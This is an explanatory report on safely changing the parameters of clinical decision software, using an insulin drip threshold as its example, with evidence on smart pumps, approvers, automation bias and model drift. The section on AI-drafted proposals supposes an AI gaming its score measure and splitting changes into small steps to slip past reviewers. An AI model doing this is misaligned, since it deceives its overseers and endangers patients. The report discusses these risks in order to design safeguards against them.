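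Wu and colleagues recommend that clinicians who didn't write the rule review a sample of the results, with extra cases from close to the cutoff. On the insulin unit, those extra cases would be readings between about 70 and 90. The team records the reviewers' disagreements as a sign that the rule may be unclear. Wu and colleagues suggest a minimum of a few hundred transactions for each pathway and unit, but call this a working figure that hasn't been validated. It would be far too few to detect a rare harm such as ketoacidosis.

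The unit should also keep the shadow results off the nurses' screens. If a nurse sees "version 15 would stop this drip" and stops the drip, the new threshold has affected care before anyone has approved it.

ClinGuard's procedure is still a specification with a prototype. The team has not calibrated the thresholds on a hospital's own data, and nobody has used the system in live care.

### Signing the new version

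The chief pharmacist signs the exact file that passed the tests. If the analyst corrects even a typing error afterwards, the file's hash changes and the tests have to run again.

US rules on electronic signatures (Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations) usually don't apply to this signature. Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require someone to keep or that someone submits to the FDA. These include a device maker's design records, but generally not a hospital's decision about its own insulin protocol. The hospital's records may fall under Part 11 if it is testing the software in a clinical trial that the FDA regulates.

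Part 11 is still a useful model. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The signature must belong to one person and stay linked to its record, so that nobody can copy it to another record. Unless it uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and password. Part 11 doesn't require a cryptographic signature, so a system can comply and still lack the tamper check that a cryptographically signed parameter file provides. Version 14 of the insulin file has a cryptographic signature but gives only the approver's job title, so version 15 should add the approver's name, the time and the meaning of the signature.

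### Release, monitoring and rollback

The analyst releases version 15 on a weekday morning, when the people who understand it are at work. Before the switch, the release program lists every patient whose drip is running with a glucose of 70 to 79, because the limit check will stop those drips within five minutes. Nurses need the new printed protocol at the same time, or a nurse who takes over from the software will use the old threshold of 70.

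The limit check rejects any file whose version isn't current, so if the version number changed to 15 before the new file arrived, all 20 drips would enter the safe state together. The computer should therefore hold both the old and new files and use whichever matches the current number.

After release, the lead consultant watches for both the benefit and the harm. At the rate in the replay, the unit would have had about 40 readings below 70 in a typical week. Chance alone could easily change that count by a dozen, so a first week with 30 would be encouraging but not convincing.

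ClinGuard uses a cumulative sum to find small changes that persist. Suppose the insulin unit normally has 20 readings a week above 250 mg/dL in the hours after a stop. It could ignore an excess of up to 3 and add up the rest:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + this week's count − 20 − 3).

Weekly counts of 25, 27, 26 and 27 give totals of 2, 6, 9 and 13. No single week looks alarming, but an alarm set at 12 would prompt a review in the fourth. ClinGuard calculates a new baseline whenever a policy changes. For this check, the insulin unit should keep the old baseline until the review is over, because a new one would make any harm from version 15 look normal.

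Rollback also needs preparation, because the limit check stops anyone from restoring an old file such as version 14. The chief pharmacist can sign a version 16 with the old threshold of 70 on the same day as version 15, and keep it in reserve. If the lead consultant orders a rollback, the analyst can release version 16 within minutes. A nurse still has to check each patient whose drip has stopped, because changing the threshold back doesn't restart the insulin safely.

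### Formal rules on who may configure the software

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Under its decision support criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), the software must allow configuration by "a limited set of identified users based on a user's role" (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2024). ONC explains that the software need not offer this capability to every user. A hospital using certified software can therefore restrict who edits its rules, but the criterion doesn't require a second person to approve an edit.

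The criterion is changing. ONC published a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including decision support, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven.

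For decision support, the main loss is information about predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the end of AI "model cards", the summaries that describe a tool. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to supply 31 facts about each tool, including its training data, validation and known risks, or apply risk management to it. One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Most of the public comments on the proposal opposed the change, and some argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. The requirement for role-based configuration appears to remain, but a hospital should check the amended text. A committee that wants the 31 facts when a vendor updates its dosing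 model will need to require them in the contract.

England has two NHS standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. The long-standing editions date from 2018, and a hospital should check which edition is now in force. Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training and experience, oversees the safety work. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and severe it would be, and what reduces the risk. The organisation then argues in a safety case report that the remaining risk is acceptable.

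To raise the threshold from 70 to 80, the hospital would have to revisit its DCB0160 hazard log. "Insulin continues while glucose is falling" might become less likely, and "insulin stays off too long in type 1 diabetes" more likely, with an early repeat reading as the safeguard. The manufacturer's DCB0129 work should already cover the range of thresholds that the software permits. These standards require a reasoned safety argument, whereas the American criterion requires a software function. Neither the standards nor the criterion replaces separation of duties or a signed file, so the hospital has to add those. If the software is a regulated device, the hospital must also stay within what the regulator authorised.

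### May the AI draft the proposal?

An AI that receives every glucose reading may be the first to detect that lows often follow readings in the 70s. Letting it draft a change request is reasonable, provided a person checks the draft, submits it and takes responsibility for it. That person counts as the proposer and so can't approve the request.

The risk is in what the AI chooses to present. An AI scored on time in range might propose a higher upper target, which would raise its score without improving any patient's glucose. The approver should therefore see:

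- a statement that an AI wrote the draft, with its version and the measure its developers score it on;
- the exact differences between the current and proposed files, produced by the release program;
- replay and shadow results from test software that the AI can't alter, on cases it didn't choose;
- the evidence against the change, and which patients the AI left out of its analysis;
- every earlier change to the same parameter.

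The history of earlier changes matters because an AI can split a large change into half-unit steps that each look small. Learning from overrides can cause a similar drift. The hospital should also limit how many drafts the AI can submit, because a committee that meets once a month can't review 40 requests properly, and reviewers make mistakes even when they have time.

### An urgent change at night

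Suppose a drug-safety alert arrives at 2 a.m., after version 15 has gone live. It warns that a medicine many patients on the unit receive can make the bedside meters read up to 15 mg/dL too high. A meter could show 95 for a patient whose true glucose is 80, and the drip would keep running.

Staff can do some things without changing the protocol. Nurses can send blood samples to the laboratory if the laboratory's method is unaffected, and any nurse or doctor should be able to pause the AI or stop a drip without asking a committee. ClinGuard includes a kill switch that shuts down a whole pathway during an incident. If only two patients take the medicine, a doctor can order a higher stop threshold for each of them as a patient setting.

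If most of the unit is affected, a temporary threshold of 95 is sensible. The on-call intensive care doctor requests it and the on-call pharmacist signs it, so the change still needs two people. The pharmacist's emergency key works only for changes the committee has listed in advance, such as raising the stop threshold or lowering the maximum rate, and only within the declared ranges. The pharmacist could not use it to raise the maximum from 8 to 12. The automatic test cases still run, because they take seconds, but shadow mode has to be done later.

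The temporary authority should end at a fixed time, perhaps 2 p.m. the same day. An automatic return to 80 would be dangerous if the meters were still wrong, and keeping 95 indefinitely would make an overnight decision permanent without a proper review. It would be safer to alert the committee in the morning and, if nobody has decided by 2 p.m., keep the threshold at 95 but hand dosing over to the nurses, with a printed protocol that also uses 95.

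At the review, people who weren't involved overnight read the alert, the names and times in the log, and the readings of every patient affected. They then confirm, replace or reverse the change through the normal change path. They should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If staff use it every week, the ordinary committee may be too slow, and people may be calling routine changes urgent to avoid the wait.

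## Do fixed limits and human approval prevent harm in practice?

Infusion pumps are the longest-running test of whether fixed limits protect patients. Manufacturers began building dose limits into them at the end of the twentieth century. By 2018, 89.5% of US hospitals were using these "smart" pumps, according to a survey cited in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026).

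### How a drug library limits a dose

A drug library holds each medicine's standard concentrations and dose limits. To start an insulin drip, a nurse picks insulin from the library and enters a rate, and the pump compares the rate with insulin's limits. With a soft limit of 6 units an hour and a hard limit of 8, the pump shows a warning at 7 and will not run at 9. Some pumps also warn about a large jump from the current rate, which helps when a nurse types 55 instead of 5.5.

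Nurses can also bypass the library by using the pump's basic mode, in which they enter only a volume per hour and the pump has no record of which drug is in the bag. If the bag contains 1 unit of insulin per millilitre, a nurse who enters 80 mL an hour gives 80 units an hour without any warning, because the hard limit applies only inside the library. Anderson's reference monitor had to handle every request, and a pump with a basic mode doesn't meet that condition.

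### A controlled trial in heart surgery patients

Rothschild, Keohane, Cook and colleagues tested the warnings in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps* (2005). All the patients were having heart surgery and had the same type of pump. The researchers switched the warnings off for eight weeks and on for eight, then repeated the cycle. The pumps kept a log throughout, so the team could also look for errors when the warnings were off.

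Researchers found 219 medication errors across 744 admissions. Of these, 25 harmed a patient, and another 155 went uncorrected and could have caused harm. The most common errors were wrong drip rates and wrong doses of drugs, such as insulin, that staff adjust to the patient's response.

The warnings did not measurably reduce serious errors (the 25 and the 155 together). The rate was 2.03 per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings off and 2.41 with them on, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.124). One likely reason is that nurses bypassed the library for about 25% of infusions while the warnings were on. If the limits had stopped half of the serious errors on infusions that used the library, and errors were equally common on the other infusions, the total would have fallen by only 37.5%.

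The trial is over 20 years old and recorded 25 harmful errors, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. But it compared periods with and without warnings on the same pumps, which few later studies have done.

### Overrides and blocked doses

Staff at some hospitals now use the library much more. Souza and colleagues, who all work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses had used the library for 96% of them. The pumps gave about 33 alerts for every 100 library infusions, and 2.5 of those 33 came from hard limits. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden.

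Many of those overrides were probably right. About 20 of the 33 alerts concerned jumps in rate, and a nurse who is deliberately raising a dose expects such alerts. Nurses also changed the infusion after about 136,000 of the 3.8 million overridable alerts, and some of those changes may have prevented serious harm. The number is unknown because the data contain no patient outcomes.

Even so, the override rates are a good reason to make the insulin unit's maximum rate a hard limit. In the Baxter data, nurses overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. If the AI proposed 9 units an hour and the software required only a nurse's confirmation, the patient would probably receive insulin at that rate.

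Hard limits look far more effective in the same data, partly because of how the researchers counted. They called an alert a "good catch" if it led to reprogramming, and hard limits accounted for 68% of good catches. But they also counted every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a good catch, even if the nurse then switched to basic mode and gave the dose anyway. Good catches therefore include both blocked attempts and changed settings, and nobody knows how many of these were errors. Hospitals that used the library for at least 95% of infusions had no better override or good-catch rates than the rest.

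*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions in five intensive care units in Bogotá during the first year of a new monitoring system. The pumps' hard limits blocked some doses that were almost certainly mistakes. Staff entered 200 mg an hour of the sedative midazolam, when the limit was 15, and 280 micrograms per kilogram a minute of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, when the limit was 0.8. Blocking these doses may have saved a life. But the limits also blocked noradrenaline at 0.9, which a doctor might reasonably want for a patient in severe shock, and the pump log counts that block the same way as the others.

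The Bogotá pumps recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 23,609 library infusions, or about 24 per 100, nearly ten times the rate in the Baxter data. Tighter limits, repeated attempts and staff who were new to the system could all have contributed. Staff ran the other 34% of all infusions in basic mode, where the limits didn't apply.

The Bogotá paper also says that the pumps demonstrated a "76% prevention" of potential adverse events. The 76% is the share of blocks, among the high-risk drugs analysed, that involved midazolam, fentanyl or noradrenaline. It does not measure how many injuries the pumps prevented. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (2025), a review, describes a study of 124,229 infusion programs in which smart pumps averted 36,942 deviations from safe limits, 26.4% of them through upper hard limits. Those deviations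 would not necessarily have hurt anyone.

### Pumps linked to electronic orders

Some hospitals connect their pumps to the electronic health record so that the ordered rate reaches the pump without a nurse retyping it. An AI that sends rates to an insulin pump would need a similar connection. In *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration* (2025), Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues found three studies that counted errors before and after hospitals connected their pumps. All the reviewers work for BD, another pump maker.

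| Setting | Errors before the link | Errors after the link | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals in San Diego | 132 in 350 infusions (37.7%) | 117 in 367 (31.9%) | 15.4% |
| Two children's facilities in Louisville | 27 in 143,997 (0.019%) | 14 in 165,342 (0.008%) | 54.8% |
| An Australian intensive care unit | 360 in 1,727 (20.8%) | 30 in 1,505 (2.0%) | 90.5% |

The San Diego and Louisville figures include only errors that a link could affect, while the Australian figures include every unintended difference that a pharmacist identified. Errors fell in all three studies, but the starting rate in San Diego was about 2,000 times the rate in Louisville. Differences in care can't plausibly explain that gap, so the teams must have counted errors very differently. The Louisville study also compared early 2020 with early 2022, and much else changed in hospitals in between.

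None of the three studies measured harm to patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) included five studies of linked pumps, all of which compared results before and after the change without a control group. The reviewers judged all five to be at serious risk of bias. *Benefits and risks of using smart infusion pumps for parenteral drug administration* (Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez, 2026), a Spanish government assessment with the same lead author, covers smart pumps in general. It concluded that the pumps may reduce some dose and rate errors, but that the evidence on clinical harm is limited.

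Dutch national advice is also cautious. *Leidraad Infusietechnologie* (2026), a guideline from the medical physics society NVKF, recommends only that hospitals "consider" pumps with drug libraries, and only if they can meet the conditions for using them safely.

Harm is hard to study because harmful errors are rare. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, Lyons and colleagues (2018) report that observers checked 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts. They found errors in 11.5%, but considered only 23 infusions (1.1%) potentially harmful and judged none of the errors likely to prolong a hospital stay. To show that a new safeguard halves potentially harmful errors, from 1.1% to 0.55%, a study would need about 8,400 infusions split equally between two groups (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), about four times as many as in Lyons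 and colleagues' study.

In the same English data, staff used the library for only 356 of the 640 infusions on smart pumps, according to Richtlijnendatabase's *Table 2. Characteristics of included studies* (2026), which summarises the evidence behind the Dutch guideline. For about a third of the 640, the library didn't list the drug. The insulin unit would have the same gap if it bought a new insulin product and nobody added it to the parameter file.

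### New limits that arrive late

Olson and Bouchard (2024) report in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process* that, on most pumps, staff have to activate a new drug library after it arrives over the network. Until they do, the pump applies the old limits.

*Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) measured the time from the release of a new drug library to the last alert from the old one at 49 American hospitals in 12 health systems. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians ranging from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days. One forgotten pump can produce a figure like that, so these delays show how long old limits remain in use somewhere in a hospital, while a typical pump updates much sooner.

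In *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) tracked whole fleets of pumps at three hospitals. The hospitals released a new library every 28.8 days on average. After each release, it took at least six days for half the pumps to update and at least 15 days for 80% to update. So for more than half of a typical cycle, at least one pump in five still had an old library.

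At each hospital, at least 16% of infusions ran on an outdated library. The old limits caused false alerts at rates of 18% to 27% across the three hospitals. They also let two infusions of high-risk drugs go ahead without the warning that the new library would have given. One was propofol, an anaesthetic, and the other was potassium chloride, which can stop the heart.

Hospitals can do better than this. The health system in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* typically gets a new library onto 75% of its pumps within 72 hours, and staff search storage units and ambulances for the rest. Olson and Bouchard report that activation at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals improved after several teams worked on it, but updating every pump promptly remains difficult.

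The insulin unit avoids most of this delay because its limit check reads one central file before each action. If the limits were stored only on the pumps, a temporary stop threshold approved at 2 a.m. might not reach half of them until the following week. The pumps still need their own library for rates that nurses set by hand. If the committee lowers the maximum from 8 to 6, a nurse using an outdated pump can still enter 8 without a warning, so the release isn't finished until someone has confirmed the library version on every pump.

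### Do the people who approve changes catch the bad ones?

Some evidence about approvers comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the thyroid and lead-test reminders had failed years earlier. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people there about pop-up alerts. Fifteen were clinicians who receive the alerts, and seven help to request, approve or maintain them.

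The hospital's committees think hard before approving a new alert, and staff first run it silently for a few weeks, much like the insulin unit's shadow mode. Old alerts get less attention. The information systems team meets monthly to look at those that clinicians almost never accept, usually 1% of the time or less, and takes some of them back to the committee that approved them, which is often reluctant to reverse its decision. The hospital retires zero to two alerts a month, out of thousands.

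This suggests that the people who approved a limit shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to keep it. If the insulin committee set the maximum at 8 and patients with severe insulin resistance are undertreated, someone outside the committee should review the figures.

The committees also tended to judge an alert by whether it worked as designed, and they didn't define success by whether it helped patients. An approver who judged a new insulin threshold this way would confirm that the drip stops at 79 and continues at 80, but might never ask whether 80 is the right threshold.

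The interviews come from one hospital, and only four interviewees sat on an approving committee. The interviews explain how approval can go wrong but don't measure how many bad changes get through.

### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, measure how many errors people miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

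Few hospitals would buy a product that is wrong 30% of the time, so these numbers won't apply directly to everyday use. But experience protected radiologists only partly, and a short run of good advice was enough for many of them to trust the bad advice that followed. After an AI has drafted ten sensible changes to the insulin protocol, reviewers may likewise trust the eleventh too readily.

Randomised studies have found the same bias with other kinds of AI. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians in one such study showed significant automation bias when a language model helped them with diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) cites another, in which clinicians diagnosed written cases less accurately after seeing advice from a deliberately biased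 model. Explanations of the model's output did not fully correct the problem. A persuasive rationale for an AI's proposal should therefore not reassure the approver.

Other experiments have found smaller or more mixed effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students, when it was wrong.

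A small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. Asking approvers how much they trust a proposal therefore cannot replace counting what they approve. The paper contrasts this result with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what is probably the same experiment and adds that wrong advice still reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

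Clinicians can also be too sceptical of AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others found clinicians dismissing alerts or trusting the AI too little. A committee that distrusts every AI-drafted change could reject a good one.

All these experiments tested decisions about patients, not the approval of parameter changes. Approvers might do better because they have days to think and can ask for more tests, or worse because they have no patient to examine and may wait months to learn whether they were right. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its advice is harder to check, and the effect of a new glucose threshold on a whole unit is hard to check. A hospital can only learn how often its own approvers miss a bad change by measuring it.

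### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second simply follows the first, both miss 20%, and the second signature adds nothing. In between, suppose the second reviewer copies the first a fraction *f* of the time and judges independently otherwise:

both miss = 0.2 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.2).

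| How often the second reviewer copies the first | Both miss | Out of 50 bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 2 |
| Half the time | 12% | 6 |
| Always | 20% | 10 |

The 20% figure is invented, but the threefold difference between the first two rows would be worth preventing in any hospital. A junior pharmacist who sees the chief pharmacist's approval at the top of the form may copy it in the reasonable belief that the chief pharmacist has checked the numbers.

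A heavy workload raises the miss rate proportionally more with two reviewers than with one. If a long agenda raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the chance that both miss the same problem rises from 4% to 16%, even if their misses are still independent. Two overloaded reviewers then do only slightly better than one reviewer with enough time, who misses 20%.

Reviewers can also miss the same things without ever speaking to each other. Suppose one bad change in ten has a fault that nobody could spot by reading the request, such as the insulin product missing from version 15's drug code table. For a reviewer's overall miss rate to be 20%, they must miss about 11% of the other bad changes. Two independent reviewers then both miss

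0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 11%,

and a third would bring that down only to about 10%. Replaying old cases exposed the missing product, while more readers would not have helped. This is why approvers need the test results in front of them.

Adding a second reviewer also blocks more good changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of good changes and both must approve, 19% of good changes are blocked. Some of those would have corrected a limit that was already harming patients.

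### Can a hospital stop approval from becoming a formality?

Busy people may approve whatever reaches them, in which case none of this arithmetic matters. The pump data make this easy to believe, since nurses overrode more than nine in ten of the alerts they could override. An approver who signs without looking provides no protection, but may still be blamed if something goes wrong.

One remedy is to plant bad change requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. For example, a planted request might propose raising the maximum rate to 12, citing a study of a different kind of patient. The 2026 sepsis paper similarly recommends training clinicians with simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues used planted errors to measure automation bias, so the method can reveal which errors reviewers miss. Their results don't show that planting errors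 makes reviewers more careful afterwards.

Planted cases also give only a rough estimate of the miss rate unless there are many of them. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A committee that handles 40 real requests a year might need two years to review 20 planted ones without overloading its meetings. The release program must also block the installation of a planted change, even if everyone signs it.

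Limiting the number of requests would give reviewers more time for each. In a one-hour meeting, forty requests leave 90 seconds apiece, while six leave ten minutes. The evidence for a limit is indirect. Clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that they override most alerts because so many are false alarms, but bedside pop-ups differ from change requests reviewed by a committee. A strict limit can also slow corrections. At the same hospital, aligning alerts with a new policy on injected contrast dye took months, partly because requests passed between committees that met monthly. The insulin unit could limit routine and AI-drafted requests while putting reports of harm first on the agenda.

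Blind second review is meant to prevent copying. The second reviewer sees the evidence and the test results, but not the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's recommendation, and records a decision before any discussion. The sepsis paper also recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first. In the X-ray experiment, participants answered before seeing the AI's feedback, but some then switched to a wrong answer, which suggests that deciding first isn't enough by itself. The hospital should therefore keep the original verdicts and require a written reason from anyone who changes theirs.

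Blind review combined with planted cases would also let a hospital check whether its reviewers' errors are independent. If two reviewers each miss 4 of 20 planted changes and their errors are independent, they should have an average of 0.8 missed changes in common. If all 20 changes were equally hard to spot, the probability of both missing the same four by chance is about 1 in 4,800. An overlap that large would probably mean that some faults are hard for both reviewers to see, since neither saw the other's verdict and so couldn't have copied it. In that case, the hospital needs an automatic test for those faults or a reviewer with different training.

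## Should any parameter be allowed to adjust itself?

A locked value that was right when the committee approved it can become wrong as patients, equipment and practice change. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, called this the "update problem". After judging a medical AI system safe and effective, a regulator can authorise only the version it examined or let the system go on learning. Babic and colleagues saw a real drawback to locking, because much of the potential benefit of medical AI comes from its ability to keep learning.

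Babic and colleagues also thought the choice between locked and adaptive systems did not address the main risks. A locked algorithm can still fail because its patients change (covariate shift) or because the same findings come to mean something different (concept drift). An unstable model may also treat two similar patients differently. The group therefore wanted regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans written in advance for future changes.

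Their essay is about algorithms that learn. For the insulin unit, the narrower question is whether software may change a number such as the stop threshold without a person approving each change.

### Three positions

Some specialists want a person to approve every change. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, calls for a responsible approver, version control, an audit trail and a rollback plan for each update. Performance can fall for many reasons, including a new scanner or a different stain, so the review treats retraining as an option once someone has found the cause. If the cause is a badly adjusted scanner, automatic retraining would adapt the model to the fault and hide it.

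Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe dangers that support requiring approval for every change, though they don't insist on it. A system that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier and suddenly perform badly. An attacker who feeds it false data can affect every later patient, rather than just individual results as in a locked system. Copies at different hospitals also come to behave differently. If ten hospitals let their stop thresholds adjust themselves, a nurse who works at two of them could see the same glucose reading stop the drip at one and not the other. Hatherley and Sparrow also see benefits, such as tuning a device to one patient's body as it changes over the years.

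Others would let software adjust itself within a range set by people. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* calls this range a change envelope. The manufacturer has to show that the device stays safe and performs adequately anywhere inside it, for example by guaranteeing a minimum sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds). Users may also be able to reject a change or return to an earlier version. RAPS points out that supervising what a device learns is different from supervising its use. On the insulin unit, a nurse who can stop the drip by hand controls how the device is used, but may have no say in the threshold the software has learned.

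A third group would have the regulator approve the method of updating in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, then releases updates that pass without asking the regulator again. In the United States this is now called a predetermined change control plan. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in Europe in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*. Several of them worked for health software companies, which would benefit from faster updates. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* goes further and treats constant change as normal. It proposes adaptive trials that test the whole system, including its users, the workflow and the way it updates.

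A hospital could combine these approaches, for instance by requiring an update to pass predefined tests and stay within a range. Ranges and tests only protect patients from problems that somebody thought of when writing them, so the main disagreement is over how much harm people can foresee.

### The cost of standing still

The best-documented drawback of a fixed model is lost calibration, meaning that predicted risks stop matching what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them will have the event.

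EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the model was predicting 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

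Van Calster and colleagues give a second example from American veterans' hospitals. Researchers built several models of kidney injury from 2003 data and followed them until 2012. All of them increasingly overestimated the risk, whether they used simple regression or neural networks.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation, with their models and decision thresholds unchanged. Calibration drifted in all four, and the drift was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. A study of four systems at one organisation can't show how common such drift is elsewhere. But missing and late data are useful warning signs, because staff can see them before they know how patients fared.

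Some changes are sudden. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the number of women an AI system would have recalled for more tests. The AI hadn't changed, but its decision threshold no longer suited the new images.

Drift is not inevitable, though. In a study of about 13.1 million later healthcare visits, a suicide risk model stayed accurate, and rebuilding it every year brought no consistent advantage (cited in Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*).

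### Updating can help or harm

Ma and colleagues also tested how much of a model to change when it drifts. They built a screening score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score overestimated the average risk in three of them. The simplest repair, intercept recalibration, moves every student's predicted risk in the same direction without changing their order. For example, a small correction might turn 10% into 9.1%. The most extensive repair was to recalculate the weight of every question.

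With only 250 new records, the simple repair beat the full one in all 50 repetitions. Even the simple repair needed a fair amount of data to be dependable, meeting the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 records and in at least 92% with 2,000. Similar evidence comes from a registry of Polish intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that many individual risk factors changed in importance, but the model mainly needed a correction to its overall level of risk.

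An update that improves a model on average can still help some groups of patients less than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on American veterans between 2013 and 2023. Their software monitored the models' calibration and corrected them when it worsened. Over ten years it corrected the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. This kept the models better calibrated overall. But the pneumonia model had become less accurate for Black patients than for white ones, and the updates didn't close that gap. They also improved its calibration more for men than for women, who had about a tenth as many operations in the data.

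Automatic adjustment can also spoil a model that works well, which *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes as a model becoming a victim of its own success. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of septic shock for each of 100 patients, and doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients go into shock, so the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If software then lowers the prediction to 20%, and doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating such patients early, and the number going into shock will rise back to 40 in 100.

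Finally, many apparent improvements are luck. Suppose a developer tries 30 new versions of a model, none of them truly better than the old one, and chance moves each measured score by about 1 percentage point. The best of the 30 will look about 2 points better on average. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) found that, across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that looked better in validation were no better, or were worse, on data set aside from the start. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

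Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update using two-thirds of the available data and test it on the remaining third, rotating until each third has been used for testing. The update goes ahead only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This cut false improvements to 1.7% or less of accepted updates, and from 20% to none in 12 clinical tasks. A rule this strict will also reject some small but real gains.

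### What carries over to a protocol parameter

Protocol parameters can go out of date. A stop threshold of 70 would be too low if the insulin unit bought glucose meters that read higher than the old ones. The mammography case is similar. A committee or program that tries 30 thresholds on old records and keeps the best may also choose one that did well only by chance.

But the evidence on calibration applies less to a stop threshold than to a risk model. EuroSCORE became less accurate partly because surgery became safer. A glucose of 50 mg/dL is still dangerous, as it was in 2001, because the harm depends mostly on how the brain uses glucose, which doesn't change when a hospital gets new patients or a new record system. I expect a good threshold to last much longer than a good risk model, unless the meters, the insulin or the timing of readings changes.

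A risk model's predictions can also be checked against whether the patient dies or survives, but no observation shows which stop threshold is correct. Raising the threshold prevents some lows and causes some rebounds, so people have to decide how many rebounds are worth accepting to prevent one low. Software can estimate this trade-off, but it can't determine the best threshold unless someone first assigns a value to each kind of harm.

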